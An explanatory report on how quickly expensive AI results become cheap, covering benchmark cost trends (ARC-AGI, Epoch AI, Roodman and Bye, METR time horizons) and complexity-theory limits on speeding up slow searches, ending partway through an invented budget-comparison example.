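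Before o3, language models had only partly succeeded on these puzzles, and only with a great deal of computing. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent when it answered directly. In June 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached about 50 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each. ARC Prize nevertheless argued that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to o3's results. Within two years, language models went from failing to reach o3's level to reaching it at high cost, and then to reaching it fairly cheaply.

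Costs rose again with harder puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent at $0.81 a puzzle. A program from the company Poetiq, which has the model revise its answers repeatedly, raised that to 54 per cent at $31 a puzzle, or 38 times the cost. A system can also use far more tokens than a puzzle requires. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version designed to think longer, used 138,000.

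### Why estimates run from 9 to 900 times a year

While ARC-AGI-1 is a single test, Epoch AI surveyed six benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and conversation. For each of many target scores, it found the cheapest model that reached the score at each date and fitted a trend to the prices. Across these targets, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

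Three of the survey's series show where much of this spread comes from. Prices are per million tokens, and the last column uses only the first and last price in each series.

| Result to match | First price | Last price | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on general knowledge | $60 | $0.07 | 34 months | 10-fold |
| GPT-4 on PhD-level science | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 months | 27-fold |
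| GPT-4o on PhD-level science | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 months | 1,200-fold |

Epoch AI fits its trends to every price in a series, so its rates differ somewhat from these figures. For GPT-4's science score, the fitted rate is 40-fold.

In the third series, the price fell about 62-fold, and the very high annual rate comes from extrapolating that pace for another five months. The series contains only four models, and its last drop, from $2.19 to $0.12, came from one small model, Phi 4. The price fell most slowly in the longest of the three series, which is less sensitive to any one release.

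Prices also fell faster in the later part of the survey. When Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, even though many of the target scores were older. Epoch AI didn't estimate how much of this came from smaller models, cheaper hardware or lower profit margins.

The method favours fast declines. A model enters a series only if it is cheaper than every earlier model with the required score, so a long pause after the last price drop has no effect on the trend. Epoch AI also reported a trend only if the series had at least four points, which leaves out any result whose price fell only once or twice.

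The survey excluded reasoning models, whose long outputs make the price per token misleading. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) called the survey poor evidence for tasks that need long outputs, and warned that training aimed at benchmarks had probably distorted its results. It roughly estimated that costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

In one of its examples, scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The token count fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token from the newer model cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

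### Thirteenfold a year, but slowing

The newest estimate comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They measured the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They counted the cost per question instead of the price per token, so their figures include the cost of reasoning models' long outputs. On average the cost fell by 47 per cent per quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall over a year.

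Costs fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year for mathematics and 7 to 10 for games. They fell much faster in Roodman and Bye's leading example. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, cost about $0.30 per question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. This was a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, which is six times the average rate.

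Prices fall fastest just after a result first becomes possible. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall by a factor of 75 a year at first and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. One explanation they suggest is that a company can briefly charge extra for an ability no competitor offers.

This slowdown matters most for results that start out extremely expensive. The next table shows how long AI's cost would take to fall to a person's if it fell 13-fold every year, and how long it would take if the yearly rate instead declined steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stayed there.

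| Starting cost ratio | Constant rate | Slowing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 years | 7.1 years |

The slowing rate is better for a result that costs ten times a person's pay and worse for one that costs a million times as much. Both columns assume that the rates Roodman and Bye found on benchmarks apply to the work in question.

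A reader commenting on their article expected the total cost of open-ended work to fall much more slowly, because the buyer also pays for repeated attempts, for checking, and for a person who approves the result. Another reader objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so subsidy may explain some of the fall. If so, prices could rise again without any change in the technology.

Prices within one class of model fall far more slowly than the cost of a fixed result. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token halves every 1.10 years for the cheapest class and every 1.55 years for the middle one, or falls 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. The cost of a fixed result can fall faster because buyers can move to a cheaper class once it becomes good enough, or choose a model that needs fewer tokens. A company that always buys from the same class gets better models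 for its money, but its bill doesn't shrink thirteenfold a year.

### From three days to contest time

The record from the International Mathematical Olympiad is of time instead of money. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal. They solved one within minutes but needed up to three days for others. People first translated the problems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in it.

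A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported solving five of six problems within the contest's time limits, enough for gold. Their new systems read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had earned perfect scores.

Work that took days in 2024 took hours in 2025, and was done to a higher standard. The drop in elapsed time is what the assumption predicts, but the improvement came from a change of method, not just from running AlphaProof faster, and each year's contest has new problems.

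The systems also may not have become cheaper to run, since parallel attempts save time but not compute. Redwood Research thinks some of the key advances behind the 2025 olympiad gold medals were probably ways to make productive use of much more compute relative to human cost. The olympiad is therefore good evidence that a slow success can later take fewer hours, but not that it becomes cheap.

### Which results get a cost record

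People tend to hear about the costs that have fallen dramatically. To avoid that bias, someone would have to list expensive successes as they happen and follow all of them, including those that later developers ignore. Suppose 100 results start at a thousand times human cost and 20 become affordable within three years. A chart of only those 20 would make it look certain that expensive results become affordable in that time, although the other 80 did not.

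Tracking the price of a given score over the years requires several later models that reach that score, and someone who still runs the test. Records can also leave out the most expensive runs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That limit would exclude the larger o3 run, which cost an estimated $456,000.

Developers also train models specifically for popular benchmarks. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much difference the training made. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. The Epoch AI survey notes that using knowledge about benchmarks in training seems to have become more common among developers since 2024.

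Keeping test puzzles private only partly protects against contamination. Chollet and colleagues argue that a reasoning model's performance depends on how well its training covered the subject, which creates new forms of contamination even when the exact questions are secret. A small model can then match an older one cheaply on a familiar kind of puzzle without matching it elsewhere. Epoch AI raises a similar concern that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general.

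Setups tailored to one test pose the same problem. The Decoder reports that Poetiq's program raised GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-2 to 75 per cent without specially training the model. One observer objected that the approach is specific to ARC-AGI and may not transfer to real work.

None of these sources measures how much of the fall in cost comes from such specialisation. Researchers could test for it by taking an old model and a cheap new one with equal benchmark scores and giving both new tasks that require the same skills. If the cheap model did worse, part of the apparent saving would not carry over to other work.

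Some results have become cheaper much more slowly than the famous ones. At the rate of the FrontierMath example, a result that cost a thousand times a person's pay would take just over four years to cost the same as that pay, compared with 2.7 years at the average rate. Chollet and colleagues also disagree that efficiency follows automatically once a system is accurate enough. They wrote in January 2026 that the remaining accuracy gap on the first two ARC-AGI tests was mainly a matter of engineering, while the efficiency gap still required fundamental science and new ideas.

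It is too early to say whether any expensive language-model result will stay expensive for decades. Roodman and Bye trace commercial use of these models back only to November 2021. Nearly five years of data can rule out a general failure of the assumption but cannot show that exceptions are rare.

### Ord's hourly cost

METR's time horizons are the main source of data on the cost of new records. If a model's horizon doubles while the cost of a task at that horizon quadruples, AI has become more capable but less competitive with people. The philosopher Toby Ord investigated whether this was happening in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025).

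Ord wanted to calculate each model's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's 50 per cent horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human working hours. He could not use METR's total spending, because METR runs models until they stop improving and often spends far more than necessary. He instead used a METR chart of the horizon each model reaches at different budgets.

Let h(C) be the horizon at a budget of C dollars per task. The hourly cost is C/h(C). On a chart with logarithmic axes, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper lines lie further to the left. Ord marked two points on each model's curve:

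- The sweet spot is where the curve touches the cheapest of these lines. Up to that point, a 10 per cent increase in budget lengthens the horizon by more than 10 per cent, and beyond it by less.
- The saturation point is where a 10 per cent increase in budget lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent. Ord acknowledges that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

At their most cost-effective points, o3 cost $40 an hour and Grok 4 cost $0.40, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. Costs rose steeply beyond those points, and Grok 4 reached $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau. The budget for each of the two OpenAI models is its hourly cost multiplied by the task length.

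| Model | Length of task for a person | Hourly cost | Budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

For GPT-5, a horizon 2.7 times as long required about 25 times the budget. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord regarded this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, so that practical use would lag further and further behind METR's trend.

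The evidence that hourly cost has risen over time is thin. Ord compared hourly cost with horizon length and did not plot it against release date. o3 and GPT-5 were among the most expensive models in the chart, but METR had estimated their costs from the prices of o1, an older and expensive model. Ord warned that their true costs could be several times lower. Some models also did not submit their answers until the budget was nearly gone, which makes a curve look flat while the model is still making progress.

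Even if the figures are right, they describe frontier models and don't show how long high costs last. In its reply, Epoch AI pointed out that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out. If costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, o3's $350 an hour would drop to an engineer's $120 in six to eight months. Counting the half of attempts that fail would double the starting cost and extend the wait to 9 to 13 months. Ord himself concluded that users would have to wait for costs to come down, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

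### A budget for long tasks divided by a short horizon

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data reached the opposite conclusion about the costs themselves. It covered tasks that each model had completed and that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. It estimated the cost of each success from its token count and divided that by what a person would have cost. For recent frontier models, the median ratio was about 3 per cent and showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

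The main objection to Ord's calculation is that it divides the budget C by a horizon much shorter than the longest tasks C has to cover. METR's chart applies C as the spending limit for every task and counts any attempt that would exceed it as a failure. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to the results on all tasks, so an occasional success on a very long task can raise it, but only if the limit is high enough to cover that attempt.

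A hypothetical model's successes all cost exactly $1 per hour of human work. Its horizon is two hours, partly because it sometimes completes eight-hour tasks for $8. A spending limit of $2 per task would turn those eight-hour successes into failures and shorten the fitted horizon. Restoring the two-hour horizon requires a limit of $8, and dividing $8 by two hours gives an hourly cost of $4, four times the true figure.

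GPT-5 shows the effect in real data. Its successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it reached a horizon in that range only with a cost limit above $10. Above $10, most of the growth in the horizon came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across models, the reanalysis found that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much, the method cannot reliably show a trend either.

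The objection is correct about what users pay, since the bill depends on what their attempts actually use and a spending limit only caps the cost of each attempt. Ord's figures are more useful to an evaluator choosing a limit high enough to measure the whole horizon.

The ratio of 3 per cent is too low for most budgeting, however, because it covers only successes. If attempts succeed with probability p, and successes and failures cost s and f on average, the cost per success is

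s + f(1 − p)/p.

At a 50 per cent success rate, each success costs on average as much as one successful attempt plus one failed attempt. If a successful attempt costs 3 per cent of the human cost, the total is 6 per cent when a failed attempt costs the same and 33 per cent when it costs ten times as much. In the reanalysis, including failures changed the median little for most models but raised it for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were expensive.

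Someone also has to check which attempts failed. If checking an attempt takes a person a tenth of the time needed to do the task, checking two attempts adds 20 per cent of the cost of having a person do it, which is several times the cost of the computing. METR scores its tasks automatically, so its data leave out this cost.

Selection may also make the ratio look better than it would on ordinary work, because among tasks of equal length, models probably succeed more often on those that are cheap for them. The reanalysis acknowledges this bias and puts more weight on the trend than on the level. If the bias stayed about the same from model to model, the lack of an upward trend would still be informative.

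A further test in the reanalysis asked how fast horizons would grow if users refused to pay more than a set fraction of human cost. This affordable horizon is the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost within the limit, given success) ≥ 0.5.

Since 2024 the horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at 1/4 of human cost, capped at 1/32, or not capped. A strict cap shortens the horizon at any given date but hardly slows its growth. If a cap cut the horizon in half, a user who kept to it would be about three months behind one with unlimited money. For software tasks with automatic scoring, this is the best evidence that affordable capability follows closely behind the frontier.

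### Larger tasks or more compute per hour of work

Rising bills do not settle the matter, because the work has grown too. The cost of a task at a model's horizon is

C = ρ × w × h,

where ρ is the cost ratio, w is a person's hourly pay and h is the horizon in hours. If the horizon grows eightfold and the cost also grows eightfold, ρ stays the same. If the cost grows 64-fold, ρ has risen eightfold, and a few more such steps would make the model more expensive than a person.

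Redwood Research uses the term inference scaling only for gains that come from a higher ρ, because those gains run out once AI costs as much as people. It expects a typical model's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does, and then much faster near the limit of the model's ability. A better model's cost stays proportional up to longer tasks. Redwood Research illustrates this distinction with invented data, which can't test it, but the flat cost ratios in the reanalysis of METR's tasks do support it.

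In some fields, cost may stay proportional to the horizon only over a short range. For work that is easy to check, such as speeding up a program, Redwood Research expects a wide range of budgets in which eight times as much compute might only double the horizon. The ratio of AI cost to human cost would then quadruple with each doubling of the horizon. After three doublings, it would rise from 3 per cent to 192 per cent, almost twice what a person costs.

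AISI has measured how token use grows with task length. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it found the fewest tokens with which any agent succeeded. This number rose as T^α, where T is the time a human needs for the task and α is between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five times as many tokens if α is 0.7 and ten times as many if α is 1. At α = 0.7, the cost per hour of human work is half as much for the longer task if the price per token stays the same.

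AISI's own illustration suggests a much steeper rise, with an agent using thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so a thousandfold increase in tokens would mean α is about 1.7. At that rate, a task ten times as long would cost about five times as much per hour of human work. The illustration is loose and the fitted values deserve more weight, but the two lead to opposite conclusions about whether long tasks cost more per hour of human work than short ones.

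Using the cheapest success also affects the fitted values. Short tasks have more successful attempts, so an unusually cheap one is more likely, which exaggerates how fast cost rises with task length. Token limits have the opposite effect because they remove the most expensive successes on long tasks. AISI's measurements are useful for setting the minimum budget for a test of a given length, but a user's average bill also includes the less efficient successes and all the failures.

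## What mathematics says about speeding up a slow search

Cost records cover only a few years, so they can't show whether everything AI now does slowly will eventually become fast. Mathematicians have answered a more general version of that question by proving that some problems can be solved by a slow method but not by any fast one.

In these proofs, a problem is an endless family of questions, such as who wins from a given position on a board of any size. The proofs are about how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the input, n. A method that takes n^2 steps needs four times as many when n doubles, while one that takes 2^n steps needs twice as many when n grows by just one. Theorists usually ignore constant factors, so they treat 5n^2 and 5,000n^2 as the same rate of growth, and a faster chip changes only the constant.

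### Problems with no fast method

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. For example, a computer can solve some problems in n^3 steps, where n is the length of the input, that no program can solve in n^2.

The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, padded with blanks to length n. The task is to run that program on its own text for n^2.5 steps and then give the opposite of its yes-or-no answer, or answer "no" if it hasn't finished. A computer can do this in fewer than n^3 steps once n is large. Suppose a program could do the same task in some multiple of n^2 steps. With enough padding, it would finish within the n^2.5 steps when run on its own text, and it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so no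 such program exists.

A slow solution therefore doesn't always lead to a fast one. But this problem is contrived, and nobody would want to solve it for its own sake.

Chess is a more natural example. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on boards of n by n squares, where each side has one king and the number of other pieces grows with the board. They proved that the time needed to decide whether White can force a win grows exponentially with n. They arranged the pieces so that play imitates a logic game already known to take exponential time to solve. A fast method for every chess position would therefore solve that game quickly too, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. Unlike most hardness results in computer science, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

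The result sets no useful limit on ordinary chess, because the board always has 64 squares. A table with the best move for every position would allow perfect play with one lookup per move. The full table would need around 10^44 entries, but programmers have built such tables for every position with up to seven pieces. They did the slow computation once, and a program can now look up the answer almost immediately. But the widely used Syzygy tables take about 150 gigabytes of storage for six pieces and more than a hundred times as much for seven.

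Playing well also takes much less computation than playing perfectly. Alsakka's small network chose reasonable moves in about 2 milliseconds without searching. Even with alpha-beta pruning, the search grows exponentially, but engines that relied on it beat the best human players.

### Searching without clues

Some searches are slow because a failed guess provides almost no information. Suppose someone has hidden a prize at random in one of N boxes, and opening a box shows only whether the prize is in it. Each empty box rules out only itself, so any method needs about N/2 guesses on average. For a random 40-bit key, one of about 1.1 trillion, that is about 550 billion guesses. A thousand computers can split the guesses and finish a thousand times sooner, but the total work stays the same.

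Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer needs only about 0.79 times the square root of N steps, or roughly 820,000 for the 40-bit key. In 1997 Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani published a proof that no quantum method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The prize's location can affect the computer's state only slightly at each step. The chance of success after k steps is therefore at most a constant multiple of k^2/N, so it stays small until k is comparable to the square root of N.

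Training on past searches does not help here, because the position of the last prize gives no information about where the next one is. This is the extreme case of a task in which every problem needs its own search.

Few useful tasks are like this. For instance, people build passwords from names, dates and keyboard patterns, so a program trained on leaked passwords can try the likely ones first. If half of all users choose from the same million passwords, half the searches end within a million guesses, even when there are a trillion possibilities. The lower bound still holds for random passwords. How far training can speed up a search therefore depends on how much structure the task has and whether a model can learn it.

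### A slow method for every problem with a checker

In 1973 Leonid Levin described universal search, a single method that works on any problem with a reliable checker if some program can solve it. It takes turns running all possible programs and passes their outputs to the checker. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a share of the running time proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so short programs get more time than long ones. If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, universal search finds an answer in about 2^ℓ × t steps, plus the time for checking.

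The length ℓ of the best program does not grow with the input, so 2^ℓ is a constant. Apart from that constant and the time spent checking, universal search is as fast as any method anyone could discover. But the constant makes it useless in practice. Even if the best program is only 125 bytes (1,000 bits) long, the constant is about 10^301, compared with the handicap of 10^340 for exhaustive search in Go.

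Since 1973, therefore, we have had a slow method for every solvable problem with a checker, including problems that no fast method can solve. As with Go, having a slow method is not by itself a reason to expect a fast one.

The same calculation shows how learning can help. Universal search has no information about which programs are promising when it divides its time among them. If a language model proposes a correct 1,000-bit program once in every thousand attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average, so the factor of 10^301 falls to about 1,000. No theorem establishes how often a model will do this on a new problem.

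### P versus NP

The best-known open question in computer science is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n^2 or n^5. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve this quickly, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution this quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, so the question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

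A standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, where each condition involves at most three variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Checking a choice is easy, but there are 2^n choices to try. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

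If P equals NP, universal search solves every problem with a fast checker in polynomial time, though the constant factor in its running time could still make it useless. If P and NP differ, some of these problems have no method that is fast on every input. Most computer scientists expect that they differ, but nobody has proved it. At the end of November 2026, *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) reported that nobody had claimed a solution to the P versus NP question.

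Even a proof of whether P equals NP would not settle what happens with AI. If they are equal, the method for solving NP problems might still take n^100 steps on an input of size n, which counts as fast in this theory but is too slow to use in practice. A proof that they differ would leave open how hard it is to solve the problems people care about.

### Work that has to happen in order

A method can also be slow because its steps depend on one another, so that extra computers don't help much. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how strongly this limits a large machine. If a fraction s of the work has to run in order and k processors share the rest perfectly, the speed-up is

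1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Suppose a task takes ten hours on one processor, and half an hour of that has to run one step at a time. With 1,000 processors, the other nine and a half hours shrink to 34 seconds, but the task still takes just over 30 minutes. That is 19.6 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast.

The fraction s depends on the method, though, and a different method may have a smaller one. Adding a million numbers one after another takes almost a million steps. A machine with enough processors can instead add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds.

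Some calculations have no known rearrangement of this kind. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest used one of them for a puzzle meant to take about 35 years. The solver starts with the number 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number with more than 600 digits, and repeats this about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the previous result. Rivest could calculate the answer quickly because he knew the fixed number's two prime factors.

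The puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, announced the answer in April 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on one core of an ordinary desktop processor. A group called Cryptophage finished a few weeks later, after computing for only about two months on a chip its members had configured for fast squaring.

Rivest's 35 years correspond to an average of about 72,000 squarings per second. Fabrot averaged about 720,000 and Cryptophage about 15 million. Neither skipped any squarings. Better chips and better arithmetic made each squaring faster, and Fabrot saved time by starting late, when processors were faster. So even a strictly serial task can run 200 times as fast as an expert planned for. The puzzle's difficulty also rests on two unproved assumptions, that nobody can quickly factor a number of that size and that no other shortcut exists.

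### What a language model can answer in one pass

The same issue arises inside language models. Most are transformers, which process all the input words in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so one pass has the same number of sequential stages for a hundred words as for a hundred thousand. When the model writes out its reasoning, each new token requires another pass that can build on the earlier ones.

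This matters for tracking a shuffle, for example. A long list of instructions rearranges five cups in a row. Someone who updates the order after each instruction can easily say where every cup ends up. But researchers believe that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the right answer in one pass for lists of every length.

This belief rests on *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), in which William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0, which contains what circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute. The proof assumes the numbers inside the network have limited precision. Tracking the cups lies outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1, a class that contains it, and most theorists think the two differ. In a 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal found that letting a transformer write a few steps, growing in number with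 the logarithm of the input length, adds little power. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

Guhao Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. Under the same assumption about TC0 and NC1, the size of a fixed-depth transformer that answers directly would have to grow faster than any power of the problem's length to solve them. A transformer of constant size can solve these problems if it writes out the steps. In the experiments, small models trained to write the steps solved nearly every problem, while those that answered directly did worse as the problems grew.

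These results limit how far developers can train a model to give directly the answers it once had to work out at length. Developers can remove many of the steps, and a deep enough network could do without any of them for problems up to any fixed size. But if the assumption is right, no single fixed network can do without them for inputs of every length.

But many steps need not take a long time. At Erdil's figure of 20 milliseconds per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 200 seconds, far less than most people would need to write as much. Faster chips would shorten that time without reducing the number of steps.

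### Hard problems with easy cases

Most of these theorems are about finding exact answers in the worst case as inputs grow without limit. A system can do useful work even if it does poorly on the hardest inputs, gives only approximate answers and handles only inputs of limited size.

3-SAT can take far longer to solve in the worst case than in ordinary cases. With 100 variables, exhaustive search may have to try 2^100 combinations of values, or about 10^30. A 1985 algorithm that Cook describes reduces the growth from 2^n to about 1.618^n, where n is the number of variables. That still allows about 8 × 10^20 steps for 100 variables, ignoring the factor for the formula's length. Yet engineers checking chip designs routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because solvers exploit regularities in the human-designed circuits that the formulas describe. The same solvers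 can fail on random formulas with only several hundred variables when there are about 4.3 conditions per variable.

Accepting an imperfect answer can also make a hard problem easy. No known method can always find the shortest route through a set of cities quickly. In 1976 Nicos Christofides gave a fast method that guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that no direct trip is longer than a detour. But approximation doesn't always help. In 3-SAT formulas where every condition involves three different variables, setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee a larger share, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once.

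Learned systems, like the solvers for chip designs, gain speed by relying on patterns in the cases they usually handle, so they can lose that speed when the cases change. Cryptographers generate keys at random so that attackers have no patterns to learn. But attackers get into networks more often through people's mistakes than by guessing keys, and mistakes do follow patterns. The bounds on blind search therefore protect a well-chosen key much better than they protect the network around it.

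### Hardness assumptions that failed

For many problems no one has proved a useful lower bound on the number of steps required, so theorists assume that the best known methods are close to optimal. They made this assumption about 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n^2 steps for 3SUM and n^3 for shortest paths, and decades of research had sped them up only by factors smaller than any fixed power of n.

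*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions with methods that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean.

The algorithm calculates selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Earlier methods either calculated each wanted entry separately or calculated the whole product. The new algorithm follows a recursive method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 but skips every branch that contributes only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success.

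The improvement is tiny at any practical size. Ignoring constant factors, the old 3SUM method takes n^2/n^1.9992 = n^0.0008 times as many steps as the new one. For a billion numbers (n = 10^9), this ratio is 10^(9 × 0.0008) = 10^0.0072, or about 1.017, so the new method saves about 1.6 per cent of the steps.

| Problem | Saving at n = 1 million | Saving at n = 1 billion | Size at which the work halves |
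|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 1.1% | 1.6% | about 10^376 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 0.7% | 1.0% | about 10^602 |

Constant factors erase even these savings. If each step of the new 3SUM method took just 2 per cent longer than a step of the old one, the new method would be slower on a billion numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the actual constants as enormous, though they expect the exponents can improve.

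The refutation matters more for what it shows about evidence that problems are hard. Researchers had proved that a fast method for any of a long list of problems would also give a fast method for 3SUM or shortest paths, and they took this as a sign that the whole list was hard. But many of the links run both ways, so one discovery sped up dozens of problems. The lack of progress on all of them had therefore been much closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens. Problems linked in only one direction, such as finding three points on a line, still have no faster method, but their link to 3SUM or shortest paths is no longer a reason to think them hard.

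Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained why their technique did not appear to work on satisfiability problems such as 3-SAT. Within weeks, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI used other methods to overturn the main assumption about those problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with 14 million output tokens and no human input. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof of the same result.

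In the new methods, the exponent is a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, it is still 0.97 for a million variables.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method is faster than the best earlier ones. Even after several improvements to the method, a formula with only as many conditions as variables would need about 2^420 conditions, while the observable universe contains around 2^266 atoms. For general formulas, Majdoddin proves that no method in a class that includes Anthropic's can be faster than the earlier ones below about 2^6000 variables, so better constants alone won't make the approach usable. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's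 method is plain exhaustive search on every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

The theory of hard problems also remains largely intact. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the failed hypothesis with a weaker one that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It allows the exponent to grow slightly more slowly than n, but not as slowly as n^0.99 or n to any other power below 1. Many of the old lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with exponents smaller by an arbitrarily small amount.

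### Tasks that people can already do

The theorems rule out a general law that every slow success can be made fast. They are least restrictive for the tasks in most capability claims, because skilled people can do them. If an engineer repairs a program in eight hours, then a physical process, in this case a human brain with a computer, can do the work in that time, so no correct theorem can imply that it must take longer. Mathematics therefore permits a cost ratio of 1 or less on such work, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will build a machine that achieves it.

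The limits matter more for results that no person can achieve quickly either, such as playing perfectly from every position on a large board or recovering a random key. They also matter for very long inputs, where a fixed number of stages is eventually too few.

Theorists can't prove a lower bound for work such as running a company or designing a drug, because a lower bound requires exact definitions of the inputs and of a correct answer, and such work has neither. Nobody knows how much of the problem's structure a model could learn, either. So theory gives no value for T, the number of years in which a slow success on such work should become a fast one, and no limit on the starting ratio from which that could still happen.

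## Ways to report a result together with its budget

People can't derive from theory a date by which a slow success must become fast, so they have to rely on measurements. They can compare these only if evaluators report budgets clearly. Evaluators can do this in several ways, and the choice can determine which of two systems looks better.

### An invented example

Suppose two models attempt the same tasks with three budgets. The cost per success is the spending per attempt divided by the success rate.

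| Spending per attempt | Model A succeeds | Model A, cost per success | Model B succeeds | Model B, cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5% | $40 | 15% | $13 |
| $10 | 30% | $33 | 24% | $42 |
| $30 | 35% | $86 | 27% | $111 |

Model A's cost per success is lowest at a budget of $10 per attempt, but its score is highest at $30. Over 100 attempts, the larger budget costs $2,000 more and produces five more successes, so each extra success costs $400. For someone who makes one attempt per task, the larger budget is worth paying for only if a success is worth more than $400.

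Model B does better at $2 and worse at $10 and $30, so the two capability curves cross. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the form of the budget-adjusted claim.

| Form of claim | Model A | Model B |
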